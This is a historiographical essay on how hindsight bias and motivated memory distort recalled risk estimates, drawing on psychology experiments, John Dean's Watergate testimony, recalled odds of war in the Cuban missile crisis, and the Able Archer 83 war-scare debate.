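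She may have arrived at that figure honestly. Since the slide, she has read the inquiry's report and learned which cracks mattered. She remembers those cracks clearly but has forgotten the reassuring signs, because they don't help to explain what happened. She can't recall her original estimate, so she starts from how likely the slide looks to her today and lowers the figure to allow for what she didn't know then. Psychologists call such a starting point an anchor, and people usually adjust too little from it. Her wish to protect her self-image also affects the figure, which will drift up if she likes to think that she saw the danger and agonised over it, or down if she prefers to think that nobody could have seen it coming.

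It may be reasonable for Calder to think now that the slide was always more likely than she had supposed. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of someone drawing balls from an urn that holds an unknown mixture of red and blue. After two red and two blue, the chance of blue on the next draw looks like one half. If the next ball is blue, the person should conclude that the chance was probably a little higher. But before the draw the person still believed it was one half, and historians are concerned with mistakes about that earlier belief.

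### Forecasts of Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow

President Nixon visited China in February 1972 and the Soviet Union in May. Before the trips, Fischhoff and Beyth gave students at two Israeli universities a list of fifteen possible outcomes of a visit and asked how probable each was. The lists included a meeting between Nixon and Mao, an agreement with Moscow on a joint space programme, and the arrest of Soviet Jews who tried to speak to Nixon.

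Weeks or months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked the students to reproduce their original probabilities. Anyone who had forgotten a figure was to give the one they would have given before the trip. The students then marked which events they thought had happened, which mattered because they often disagreed with one another and with the press.

For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students overstated their earlier forecasts more often than they understated them. The proportion was 67 percent among those who answered two weeks after forecasting and 84 percent among those who answered some months after. For events they believed had not happened, only 57 percent mostly understated their forecasts, little better than chance.

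Those percentages count people and don't show how far their memories moved. Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted straight lines to the typical (median) recollection for each original forecast. For events that students believed had happened, the line was 54 + 0.37 × the original figure. For the other events it was 7 + 0.63 × the original figure. The lines imply these recollections:

| Original forecast | Typical recollection if the event happened | Typical recollection if it did not |
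|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 20% |
| 40% | 69% | 32% |
| 60% | 76% | 45% |
| 80% | 84% | 57% |

Unlikely events seldom happened, so the 61 percent is based on fewer answers than most of the other figures. Still, the table shows that memory can reverse a comparison. A student who gave one event 60 percent and another 20 percent, and then saw only the second happen, would typically recall 45 percent for the first and 61 percent for the second. A remembered comparison is therefore reliable only if both dangers happened or neither did. If Calder says in old age that she had worried more about the slope than about drought, she may remember it that way because of the slide.

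The students' recollections also made events seem less surprising than their original forecasts implied. They believed that about one in ten of the events they had originally given no chance had happened. Yet they remembered giving almost none of the events they believed had happened a chance below 30 percent. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence discusses the experiment in its advice to intelligence analysts, and remarks that analysts rarely appear, or allow themselves to appear, very surprised by events they are following.

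Some students had missed the first session and so had never made a forecast. When the researchers asked these students what they would have said before the trip, they erred in much the same way as the others. Making a forecast therefore seems to give little protection against the bias. If nobody kept the survey in which an executive once gave a figure, that executive is no better a source than a colleague who never gave one.

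### The size of the bias

Hindsight bias is real but fairly small in most experiments. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65 percent of people who don't. An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), reported a correlation of 0.17, which is roughly the same effect on a different scale.

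It is hard to say whether these averages are too high or too low for a politician's memoirs. Both reviews found larger effects for "almanac" questions, which test general knowledge, and Guilbault and colleagues found smaller ones for real events, which suggests a smaller bias in memoirs. But few experimenters can wait thirty years before asking people to remember, and the students' errors seemed to grow over a few months, which suggests a larger one. Guilbault and colleagues also found that effects were no smaller in studies that tried to reduce the bias, so an interviewer probably can't remove it by asking a witness to be careful.

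The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a much larger error of memory among professional forecasters. In 1988 he asked experts how likely it was that the Soviet Communist Party would lose its monopoly on power within five years. In 1992 and 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, he reminded them of the question and asked what they had answered. On average they recalled a figure 31 percentage points too high, according to Tetlock's account in The Independent's *I thought Sunak would be PM. Here's what I got wrong* (2022). One expert who had said 20 percent remembered saying 70.

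The 31-point figure comes from a single question about one of the least expected events of the century, and Tetlock told the story in a popular book, so it is probably near the upper end of what to expect. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, notes that the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory, were less prone to the error. A historian therefore can't correct a minister's recollection by subtracting 31 points, because a minister who now remembers saying 50 percent may have said 10 percent or may in fact have said 50.

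### Recalled fear of COVID-19

Students had nothing at stake in Nixon's travels. The best evidence on how people remember a danger to themselves comes from *Historical Narratives about the COVID-19 Pandemic are Motivationally Biased* (Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). The study used surveys from early in the pandemic that asked people how likely they were to catch the virus and how severe an infection would be. These questions are close to the two parts of a private risk belief, although people answered on a scale from 1 to 7, not in percentages.

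In late 2022 the researchers went back to 1,644 German adults who had answered in the summer of 2020 or the following winter. About three quarters had since had at least one dose of a vaccine. The researchers reminded them of the situation at the time, showed them a graph of case numbers, and asked them to recall their answers. They then modelled each recollection as

recalled rating = constant + *a* × past rating + *b* × present rating.

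With perfect memory, *a* would be 1, and *b* and the constant would both be 0. For the likelihood of infection, *a* was 0.16 and *b* was 0.74. The estimate of *a* is imprecise, and both numbers could vary with vaccination status in the model, so these figures don't show that people had no memory of their earlier view. But people's views in 2022 predicted what they "remembered" much better than their original answers did.

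Vaccinated people remembered thinking infection was more likely than they had thought at the time. Their average rating was 3.68 at the time, but they remembered it as 4.30. Those who identified more strongly with being vaccinated, for example by saying they were proud of it, recalled higher ratings. Among unvaccinated people, those who identified most strongly with their choice recalled lower ratings.

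Each group's memories shifted in the direction that made its own choice look sensible. Knowing the outcome can't easily explain this by itself, since both groups had lived through the same pandemic. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham had concluded from the pattern of earlier results that the main causes of hindsight bias were probably cognitive rather than motivational. Both findings may be right. Blank and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned that the story of Aladdin came from Persia and then misremembered how confident they had been about it. Few people's self-respect depends on where a story came from, but many people had quarrelled with their families over vaccination. People who have taken a dangerous decision in public are more like the people in the vaccination dispute.

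Sprengholz and colleagues then tested whether people would remember better if they had a reason to. In January 2023 they asked 3,105 Germans and Austrians to recall the views they had held in December 2021. They told one group that accurate answers would improve their chances in a draw for €100, and told another how often other people had misremembered. Neither made a significant difference, though the results don't rule out a small one.

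A larger reward worked better. That July, 906 vaccinated Germans recalled their views of 2021. Half of them could each win €25, and their chance of winning rose the closer their answer was to the original. Without the bonus, people overstated their past estimate of the likelihood of infection by about 1.6 points on the seven-point scale, after adjusting for their past and present ratings. The bonus reduced this by about 0.4 points, or a quarter. Across six measures, it also made the ratings people recalled depend slightly more on their original ratings.

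The researchers argue that the improvement shows motivated memory, because the bonus had no significant effect when they asked people what time of day they had filled in the 2021 survey, which nobody has a reason to distort. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the bonus raised the weight of the true time by 0.09, about the same as the 0.08 it added for past ratings across the six pandemic measures. Only the effect on past ratings was statistically significant, but that result drew on about six times as many answers. People may also have kept no memory of the hour, in which case a bonus couldn't help them recall it. The opposite errors of the two groups are better evidence of motivated memory. However, the researchers measured identification only in the later survey, so people's distorted memories may have strengthened their identities as well as being shaped by them.

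In the fourth study, 5,121 people in ten countries guessed what others had said in the spring of 2020. In every country most people overestimated how many had expected to fall ill, and in eight of the ten most underestimated how many had thought the illness was serious. Hindsight bias would produce this pattern, because by 2023 infection had proved very common and, for most people, mild. Witnesses who report what "everyone in the office" thought may make the same kind of error.

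Without a record made at the time, researchers can't tell whether an old fear shaped a present one or the present fear changed how people remember the old one. *Emotions, preventive measures, and risk perception in post-emergency COVID-19* (2026) surveyed Italian university staff and found that those who recalled more worry from early in the pandemic also thought infection was more likely now. The study treats the early worry as an influence on today's perception of risk. But people who are worried today may also remember more worry than they felt, and a survey that asks about past and present on the same day can't distinguish between these explanations.

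### John Dean and the Nixon tapes

In June 1972 police arrested five burglars in the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building, and White House officials tried to hide their part in the affair. John Dean, Nixon's lawyer, helped run the cover-up and then described it to a Senate committee in June 1973. His 245-page opening statement recounted dozens of meetings. He had kept no diary, and had used newspaper cuttings to remind himself what he was doing on each date. Some writers called him "the human tape recorder" before anyone outside the White House knew that Nixon's conversations were being recorded. The psychologist Ulric Neisser (1981), in *John Dean's Memory*, compared Dean's testimony about two meetings with transcripts of the recordings.

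The first meeting was on 15 September 1972, the day a grand jury indicted only the burglars and two minor figures. Dean testified that Nixon opened by telling him he had done a good job and was pleased that the case had stopped there. Nixon said neither at the start of the meeting. Neisser writes of that passage that "hardly a word of Dean's account is true." Nixon did praise Dean later in the meeting, for "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean forgot this. Neisser thinks Dean remembered the meeting as he had wanted it to go.

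Dean remembered the meeting of 21 March 1973 much better. He told Nixon that day that there was a cancer close to the presidency. He had prepared the talk beforehand, used the phrase more than once, and no doubt went over it afterwards. Even so, he told the senators he had warned that the cancer would kill the president, which he had not said. He also barely mentioned the second half of the meeting, after Nixon's chief of staff, Robert Haldeman, came in. Nixon said repeatedly that day that he could find a million dollars to pay the burglars. Dean remembered the remark vividly, down to Nixon rolling back his chair, but placed it in a meeting eight days earlier.

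Dean was right on the main questions. There was a cover-up, Nixon knew about it, and he was willing to pay for silence. Neisser coined the word "repisodic" for memories like these, in which what feels like one episode stands for something that happened many times. He thought this mattered because Nixon had hoped the transcripts would discredit Dean by exposing his mistakes. Anyone who judged Dean only by how accurately he recalled each conversation would have rejected a true account of the White House. "Episodes are not the only kinds of facts," Neisser writes. But he studied only one man and two conversations, and he guessed that Dean was more self-centred than most witnesses.

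This kind of accuracy probably does not extend to probabilities. Dean remembered the general picture correctly because Nixon had shown the same attitude in meeting after meeting. Calder may likewise be right that the slope was on her mind all spring, if she often talked about it. But if she confuses 5 percent with one in three, she is wrong about the substance of her judgement, which was how large the risk was.

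Dean's own forecast supports this doubt. On 15 September he told Nixon that on election day, 54 days away, "nothing is going to come crashing down to our surprise". Nine months later, after the matter had unravelled, he testified that he had warned Nixon that it might one day do so. This was the item in his testimony closest to a statement of risk, and it was almost the opposite of what he had said.

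The tape shows that Dean didn't give the warning he later described, but he may still have thought it privately. His forecast, which came true, covered only the weeks until the election. He could have believed it and also feared that the cover-up would fail later. He was also talking to a president whose praise he badly wanted.

Repetition may preserve some numbers, as it did the cancer phrase. If Calder had told every contractor that the slope had a one in twenty chance of failing, she might well remember the figure. But people also rehearse what they say after a disaster. When Senator Howard Baker questioned Dean about the September meeting, Dean began, "As I tried to describe in my statement", and Neisser suspects that he was remembering the statement rather than the meeting. For this reason a witness's first interview is usually better evidence than the tenth, even if the tenth is more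 fluent.

### Honest error and deceit

A witness who lies says something she doesn't believe. To show that Calder lied about her estimate, a historian would need evidence of what she remembered when she spoke, such as proof that she had reread the notebook that week. The notebook alone would show only that she was wrong. Most witnesses, unlike Robert Kennedy when he drafted *Thirteen Days*, have no transcripts to work from, so historians have to rely on weaker evidence of what a witness remembered.

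One sign of an honest witness is making mistakes that don't help him. Dean gained nothing by moving the million-dollar remark to the wrong day, along with one of his own jokes. A liar has more reason to be accurate except where an error helps him. Another sign is that the truth would have helped the witness just as much. Neisser thinks Dean was not simply lying about the September conversation, partly because the real one was as damaging to Nixon as the one Dean described.

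Dean also admitted that he couldn't recall whether Nixon had actually said that nobody in the White House had been indicted, though a firm answer to Baker's question would have helped him. But when Baker kept pressing for exact words, Dean eventually gave some, and they were wrong. Hard questioning can make an honest witness more precise without making him more accurate. Vivid detail and confidence don't show that a memory is accurate either, since Dean had both when he described the rolling chair.

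The direction of a mistake can also help distinguish hindsight bias from lying or self-deception. Calder's "one in three" makes her look more reckless than her notebook does, so she is unlikely to have invented it to protect herself, and hindsight bias explains it easily. If she had said "one in a thousand", knowledge of the slide would not explain the error, and she would be either lying or deceiving herself. Dean's imaginary warning is harder to judge, because knowledge of the outcome and concern for his reputation both biased his memory in the same direction. Neisser leaves open whether Dean misrepresented that forecast deliberately.

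Many cases probably lie between the two. The Germans who remembered better for €25 could evidently have done so all along, but that doesn't make the others liars. People may not search their memories hard when the first answer that comes to mind suits them.

### Disasters, near misses and unknown outcomes

Knowing that a disaster happened raises people's recalled estimates of its risk. Pride has the same effect on someone who gave warnings at the time, such as Calder's surveyor, so historians should expect him to overstate how sure he had been. For the person who took the decision, the two pressures may conflict. Calder has a reason to recall a low figure, to avoid blame, but knowing about the slide makes a high one feel right, and nobody can say in advance which effect will be stronger.

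It is harder to predict how memory will alter a person's judgement of a near miss. Since the harm didn't happen, people should tend to recall having thought it less likely than they did, but Fischhoff and Beyth found this effect to be weak. In one of their classes, about 60 percent of the students tended to err the other way, remembering higher odds than they had given. Nixon's trips had produced less than many observers expected, and Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that the students may have remembered these disappointments as surprises. A war that almost broke out is memorable for a similar reason. How a witness remembers the risk may depend largely on whether they think mainly of the alarm or of the fact that no war followed. People may also revise their odds years later when they learn how close the harm had been, as Robert McNamara did over Cuba.

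While the outcome is still unknown, as it is for the leaders of AI companies, only a person's own later opinions can alter their memory of a past judgement. The COVID results suggest that these are enough to do so. People who have become more or less worried since 2020 will tend to remember their earlier view as closer to their present one. People who resigned over a danger and people who stayed may therefore come to remember the same period in opposite ways. An interviewer should ask a witness for today's estimate as well as the old one. If the two are the same, the witness may have held a steady view for years, or may have given today's view both times.

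## Odds of nuclear war recalled years afterwards

President Kennedy and three of his advisers each said how likely they had thought the Cuban missile crisis was to end in war. Their answers range from about zero to one in two. Writers still quote these answers as the odds of 1962, although all four men gave them after the danger had passed.

Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, wrote in his biography *Kennedy* (1965) that the president later said the chance of the Soviets going all the way to war had seemed to him at the time "somewhere between one out of three and even". The estimate of one in 100 by national security adviser McGeorge Bundy comes from a 1997 review by Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents. Blanton doesn't say where or when Bundy gave it.

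Robert McNamara and Douglas Dillon, the defense and treasury secretaries during the Cuban missile crisis, gave their odds of nuclear war at a meeting in 1987. Joseph Nye (2012), a political scientist who was in the room, reported those odds in *The Cuban missile crisis at 50*. Martin Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, cites a 1989 book on the meetings that quotes Dillon as saying "we didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange".

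| Speaker | Odds | Event | When he gave them | How they reached print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | Between 1 in 3 and even | War with the Soviet Union | Between the crisis and his death in November 1963 | Sorensen's biography, 1965 |
| Bundy | 1 in 100 | Nuclear war | Unknown | National Security Archive review, 1997 |
| McNamara | 1 in 50, raised in the 1990s | Nuclear war | 1987 | Nye, 2012 |
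| Dillon | About zero | Nuclear war | 1987 | Book on the meetings, 1989; Nye, 2012 |

### War and nuclear war

The four men may have disagreed less than they appear to in the table, because Kennedy gave odds of war and the others gave odds of nuclear war. If Kennedy thought a war over Cuba had a one in twenty chance of going nuclear, he would have put the chance of nuclear war between 1/3 × 1/20 and 1/2 × 1/20, or about 1.7 to 2.5 percent, close to McNamara's one in 50. If he thought any war with the Soviet Union would certainly go nuclear, his estimate was at least sixteen times McNamara's.

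Nobody recorded whether "war" meant nuclear war. Sorensen may have understood it that way, since he told a Harvard audience in 2007 that the two sides would have gone on escalating "until there was nothing left of either country". But he said that 45 years after the Cuban missile crisis, and he was giving his own view.

McNamara wrote in a 1986 book that he had "feared I might never live to see another Saturday night", and a year later he put the odds of nuclear war at one in 50. The two accounts are compatible, since a one in 50 chance of dying within days is frightening, but anyone who had read only the book would guess a much higher number.

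In the 1990s he learned that the Soviets had already delivered nuclear warheads to Cuba, and he then rated the risk much higher. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) quotes him as saying, long after he retired, that "we came within a hair's breadth of nuclear war without realizing it". His higher estimate reflects a danger that, by his own account, he had not seen at the time, so the one in 50 is the better guide to what he believed in 1962.

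He also said that an American invasion force "almost surely would have been met by nuclear fire", a remark that Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, uses to argue that the crisis was extremely dangerous. That remark applies only if the United States had invaded, whereas the one in 50 covered everything Kennedy might have done, including the blockade and deal he chose.

Each man had reasons to prefer a high or a low number. By 1987 McNamara was arguing for the elimination of nuclear weapons, and a high estimate would have helped his case, so his modest one is more believable. Dillon had wanted to push the Soviets harder. Nye reports that he took this line because he could not see how the crisis could become a nuclear war. Dillon may also have come to remember the risk as tiny because he had recommended running it. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also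 thought the risk had been low, and complained that the United States had let the Soviet Union off too easily.

Bundy was by temperament an optimist about the risk of nuclear war. Early in 1989, he said in the Los Angeles Times' *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents* that the risk in 1962 had been fairly small, because both leaders were painfully aware of what a nuclear exchange would do. He had learned new information at a conference in Moscow, but said it had not fundamentally changed his view. This fits his estimate of one in 100, though it doesn't show when he first thought of that number.

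Nye may have merged two meetings held in 1987. He places the meeting at Harvard, but the 1989 book prints Dillon's remark a few pages before a discussion that took place in Florida. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Participants Meet in Moscow*, Kennedy's advisers met American scholars in Florida that year, and a second meeting followed in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with three Soviets present. Confusing the two wouldn't affect the odds Nye reports. But McNamara's one in 50 depends on his memory of 1962 after 25 years and, unless Nye kept notes, on Nye's memory of 1987 after another 25.

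### How Kennedy's odds changed in the retelling

In his 1997 review, Blanton wrote that Kennedy had later estimated the odds of nuclear war at one in three. He kept the word "later" but dropped the upper half of the range and changed "war" to "nuclear war". The Harvard Gazette's *JFK and the Cuban missile crisis* (2007) gave the full range for the chance of war, but attributed it to historians looking back on the crisis rather than to Kennedy. It did so even though the article was about a public discussion with Sorensen, who had first published Kennedy's estimate.

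Graham Allison, who wrote the best-known academic book on the crisis, was on the same stage. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50*, Allison (2012) wrote that Kennedy thought "during the standoff" that the chance of escalation to war was between one in three and even. This fairly summarizes Sorensen's claim, since Sorensen presented the odds as Kennedy's opinion at the time, but a reader would naturally assume that someone wrote the number down during those two weeks. In October 2012 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists printed another version, in which Kennedy had assessed the odds of nuclear war "at one stage".

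Hellman's recent chapter describes Kennedy as "later estimating the odds of war", which is more accurate than any of these, so accounts of the figure did not simply become less accurate over time. All the versions that credit Kennedy appear to go back to Sorensen's book, and the Gazette's "historians" are probably Kennedy too, so a reader who has seen the odds in five places still has only one witness's account of them.

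That witness was a loyal aide reporting someone else's words. In *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, the historian Barton Bernstein (2012) counts Sorensen's book among the pro-Kennedy accounts that created an often false history of the crisis, sometimes by knowing deception. The deception he describes in most detail concerned the secret deal over the missiles in Turkey, which would have undermined the story that Kennedy stood firm. It is less clear why Sorensen would have invented the odds, since a high chance of war makes the peaceful ending look more impressive but the blockade more reckless.

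So Kennedy probably did say something like this within about a year of the crisis. He might have been giving a considered estimate or telling a friend a good story after a narrow escape. We don't know what prompted the remark, which day of the crisis he had in mind or whether "war" included a skirmish at sea. Peter Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, thinks that at the height of the crisis the most active participants no longer distinguished between what was probable and what was merely possible. If he is right, Kennedy may not have had a number in mind in October 1962 that he could later recall.

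Kennedy's conduct at the time is better evidence, although it doesn't reveal a number either. On 27 October he told his advisers that they could hardly invade Cuba, "with all its toil and blood", when a trade over Turkey could have removed the missiles. He was willing to accept political damage to avoid a war, but a president who put the chance of war at 5 percent might have done the same, given how destructive a war could be. The evidence supports saying that Kennedy took the danger of war seriously and was probably more worried than Dillon or Taylor, but not that he put the chance at 40 percent.

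### Critical oral history

McNamara and Dillon gave their odds at the first of a series of conferences organised by James Blight, a psychologist at Harvard's Kennedy School, and several colleagues. Blight called the method critical oral history. The organisers brought former decision-makers together with historians and newly declassified documents, so that each witness's account could be checked against the records and the memories of others who had been there. A former official who had attended a meeting in 1962 could contradict a former secretary of defense about it more easily than an ordinary interviewer could.

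In a 2024 essay for the Cold War International History Project, Blanton describes how the project began. In 1986 Blight visited the National Security Archive, which had records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, including McNamara's notes of a White House briefing on 21 October 1962. According to the notes, the general who would have commanded the air strike could not promise to destroy all the known missiles, and Robert Kennedy opposed a strike, partly because the "unpredictable" Soviet response could "lead to general nuclear war". So Robert Kennedy did connect an attack on Cuba with nuclear war that day, which Stern had doubted, although Blanton thinks he may have been speaking for the president.

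In March 1987 Blight brought Kennedy's advisers together at a resort in the Florida Keys. Bundy read out a letter from Dean Rusk, the former secretary of state, that told a story nobody else there had heard. Rusk wrote that on the night of 27 October the president had asked him to prepare a fallback. If all else failed, a former United Nations official would prompt the UN's secretary-general to propose a public trade of the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba, and Kennedy could then accept it. The story suggests that Kennedy would have gone a long way to avoid war. But Rusk was the only surviving witness, he told it 25 years late, and the editors of Kennedy's tapes have questioned it.

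That October three Soviets joined the discussion at Harvard. Raymond Garthoff, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls them knowledgeable, but according to the Los Angeles Times they had not been closely involved in the 1962 crisis. The Moscow conference of January 1989 had better witnesses, including Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the former ambassador to Washington. A Cuban delegation also came, to the Americans' surprise. Georgy Shakhnazarov (1995), in *Fidel Castro, Glasnost, and the Caribbean Crisis*, recalls suggesting that the Cubans take part to give the discussions as much reliable information as possible.

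Dobrynin challenged Sorensen in Moscow about *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's memoir, which Sorensen had edited. Dobrynin cited his own cables, which were still secret, and said that Kennedy had explicitly offered to trade the missiles in Turkey. Sorensen then admitted that he had cut a "very explicit" reference to the deal from the manuscript. This exchange shows the method at its best because Dobrynin knew what had happened, Sorensen was aware of that, and the cable supported Dobrynin when it became public in 1994.

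Participants in these meetings also changed their minds after reading documents, which helps historians understand the crisis but makes it harder to establish what the participants had believed at the time. Before the Moscow conference, the Americans saw newly released files on Operation Mongoose, the secret American campaign against Cuba. McNamara then said that "with hindsight, if I had been a Cuban leader", he might have expected an American invasion. He made clear that this was hindsight, but a less careful witness may sincerely remember what he has just read as something he believed during the crisis.

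An interviewer should therefore ask people to recall their old estimate before showing them the documents. The conferences partly did this, by luck. McNamara and Dillon gave their odds in 1987, when they knew the crisis had ended peacefully but had not heard about the Soviet battlefield weapons in Cuba. If Blight had first asked them in 1993, nobody could have separated what they feared in October 1962 from what they had learned since.

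A more basic problem on the Soviet side, noted in Blanton's 1997 review, was that the conferences had to rely on the largely uncorroborated memories of ageing veterans and their children, among them Khrushchev's son. As late as September 1994 the Russian archives had released only 700 pages on the crisis. Blanton had just given them 15,000 pages of American documents on microfiche. The American participants could check one another's recollections against documents, but often had no way to check a Soviet general's.

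### Tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba

That happened in Havana in January 1992. The organisers had expected Fidel Castro only for the opening and closing sessions, but he stayed for all four days because the newly released letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev fascinated him. General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the Soviet deployment, mentioned in his talk that the Soviet forces in Cuba had had tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons for use against troops. McNamara interrupted the translator to check that he had heard correctly. The Cold War International History Project (1992) headlined its report "Tactical Weapons Disclosure Stuns Gathering".

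The claim that the weapons had been in Cuba soon became tangled with the claim that Soviet commanders there could have fired them without asking Moscow. Scholars of Soviet command and control found the second claim hard to believe. Mark Kramer, a historian of the Soviet bloc, argued that the commanders had no authority to use the weapons without Moscow's approval. His article appeared in *From the Russian archives* (1993), an issue of the Cold War International History Project's bulletin, with a reply by Blight, Bruce Allyn and David Welch. They called it "Kramer vs. Kramer" and asked in the subtitle how there could be revisionism without an orthodoxy. In their view, the question was too new to have an established account that Kramer could overturn.

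Later documents supported Gribkov on the first claim. Blanton reports that the deployment plans included even more tactical weapons than Gribkov had described. On the second, the evidence favours Kramer, at least for the period after the crisis began. After Kennedy's speech of 22 October, Khrushchev sent orders that nobody in Cuba was to use nuclear weapons without direct orders from Moscow, according to notes his aide Vladimir Malin took at meetings of the Soviet leadership. A draft order from September would have let the local commander decide if he lost contact with Moscow, but the defence minister never signed it.

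The stronger claim was still being repeated after this evidence appeared. In 2007 the Harvard Gazette wrote that Soviet field commanders had had the authority to fire the weapons, and in 2012 Nye wrote that Moscow had authorised Soviet forces to use them against an invasion. Allison wrote more carefully that the commander "could have launched" them without further codes or commands. The hardware may well have allowed this whatever the commander's orders were, and an officer under attack might have disobeyed those orders.

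Gribkov's disclosure changed the estimate of how dangerous an invasion would have been, but it is not evidence of what American officials believed in 1962, and the surprise in Havana is only weak evidence. On 26 October 1962 John McCone, the director of the CIA, showed President Kennedy a photograph of a short-range missile launcher in Cuba and suggested the possibility of "tactical nuclear weapons for fighting troops in the field". At least two people in Washington had therefore considered the possibility thirty years before Gribkov's disclosure. McNamara may never have heard McCone's suggestion, or he may have forgotten it.

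### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, a command exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Tensions were already high, as Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, killing 269 people, and the United States was about to put new missiles in West Germany. According to a widely told story, Soviet leaders suspected that the exercise was cover for a real attack and came close to striking first. Hellman quotes Robert Gates, a senior CIA official at the time and later secretary of defense, as calling it "one of the potentially most dangerous episodes of the Cold War."

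The story began largely with Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He recalled that during the exercise Moscow sent its stations an urgent telegram that reported a nonexistent alert at American bases and suggested that a countdown to a first strike might have begun. The KGB had run a programme called RYaN since 1981 to look for signs of a nuclear attack. Gordievsky also said that officers in London sent in alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. If so, the reports are evidence of what headquarters wanted to read, and they may have frightened people there who did not know how the officers had produced them.

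Soviet officers later gave conflicting accounts. Viktor Yesin, of the missile forces, recalled that some mobile missiles had gone on higher alert. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior planner on the General Staff, told American interviewers in the early 1990s that 1983 had been a period of great tension but that nobody there had thought an attack was imminent. He suggested that the KGB had exaggerated the danger because it understood little about military matters. Both men and Gordievsky were speaking after the Soviet Union had begun to fall apart. The bigger the scare Gordievsky had reported, the more important he was as an agent, and Danilevich had a professional reason to portray the General Staff as calm.

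American officials disagreed among themselves too. In 1984 the US intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. In February 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, rejected that conclusion in a review that stayed classified until 2015. The board found that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, and that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with them on a "hair trigger". It cited unusual military activity, including an alert of Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland, and criticised the 1984 analysts for explaining away facts that did not suit them.

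The board had access to secret intelligence that historians still can't see in full, but not to Soviet records of what the leaders said to one another. It also drew on Gordievsky's reporting, so its conclusion and his memoirs are not independent evidence. The board added evidence of military activity, which other sources had detected.

Simon Miles challenged the whole account in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), using archives from the former Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. He found that RYaN was far from operational in November 1983, so it could hardly have set off a panic. He also found that the Pact's intelligence services watched Able Archer calmly and understood that it was an exercise. Kramer had earlier reached a similar view and called it a non-crisis.

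Those who still believe the 1983 war scare was real point to the Soviet air units. In January 1989 Leonard Perroots, an American general, wrote a memorandum that describes these units preparing for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The State Department published it in 2021. Perroots was the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe in 1983, and he had advised against raising the American alert in response to the Soviet activity. The archives Miles used contain little about Soviet nuclear forces, so calm reports from East Berlin or Prague don't contradict the memorandum.

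But an alert is weak evidence that anyone thought an attack was likely. If a commander thought that being caught unprepared would be a thousand times worse than the burden of an alert, he would order one whenever he put the chance of attack above one in a thousand. The alert of the air units shows that some senior officer took the possibility seriously enough to accept that burden. It is little evidence of what the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, believed, since he was seriously ill that autumn.

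Much of the dispute arises because the two sides describe different beliefs. The board thought that Soviet leaders saw a growing chance that the United States would strike first, possibly under cover of an exercise. Miles argues that they did not expect an attack that November. Both could be right if the leaders feared war within a few years but recognised that the NATO exercise was only an exercise. The claim that the world nearly ended in November 1983 is true only if someone who could order a launch held a stronger belief than either of these. The published evidence favours Miles on that claim.

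### What silence in an archive can prove

Part of Miles's case rests on what he did not find. Langlois and Seignobos distrusted arguments from silence. They accepted one only if a document's author was trying to record every fact of a certain kind and would have known the fact in question, or if the fact was so striking that the author would certainly have mentioned it. They also insisted that the silence be real, since a historian learns nothing from a missing mention if the relevant papers are lost or closed.

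In several cases, the records available to historians of the missile crisis have left out things that happened. After the deal over Turkey, for example, Khrushchev sent a formal letter that mentioned it. Robert Kennedy gave the letter back to Dobrynin on 30 October 1962, explaining that nobody could know where such letters might surface and that this one could do "irreparable harm" to his career. Bernstein notes that only about half of the president's top advisers knew of the deal. The proof was in Moscow, so for decades a historian who searched the open American files could have reasonably but wrongly concluded that there had been no trade.

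Censorship and the destruction of records also create silences. The released recording of McCone's briefing on 26 October has a 38-second gap where he raised the possibility of tactical nuclear weapons. We know what he said only because the Kennedy Library's notes on the meeting include it. In 1974 the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the recordings of their meetings destroyed. Only 31 pages of notes remain from the missile crisis, so historians cannot establish that the chiefs left a subject unmentioned.

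The Soviet silence on Able Archer is harder to judge because the most relevant archives, those of the KGB, military intelligence and the General Staff, are almost completely closed, according to Blanton's essay. Even scholars who get into such archives may see only what the staff bring them. Blanton raised this doubt about a 1997 history of the missile crisis by Alexandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who had exclusive access to Kremlin papers and did not explain the conditions of that access. Scholars in that position can cite the documents they see, but they can't conclude that a document doesn't exist because they didn't see it.

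Miles's evidence comes mostly from the Soviet Union's allies, and Moscow did not always tell them what it feared or planned. Kramer (1995) writes in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* that the Soviet Union neither consulted nor informed its East European allies about the missiles in Cuba before the Americans revealed them in 1962. A search of East German files from that summer would have found no trace of even this major deployment.

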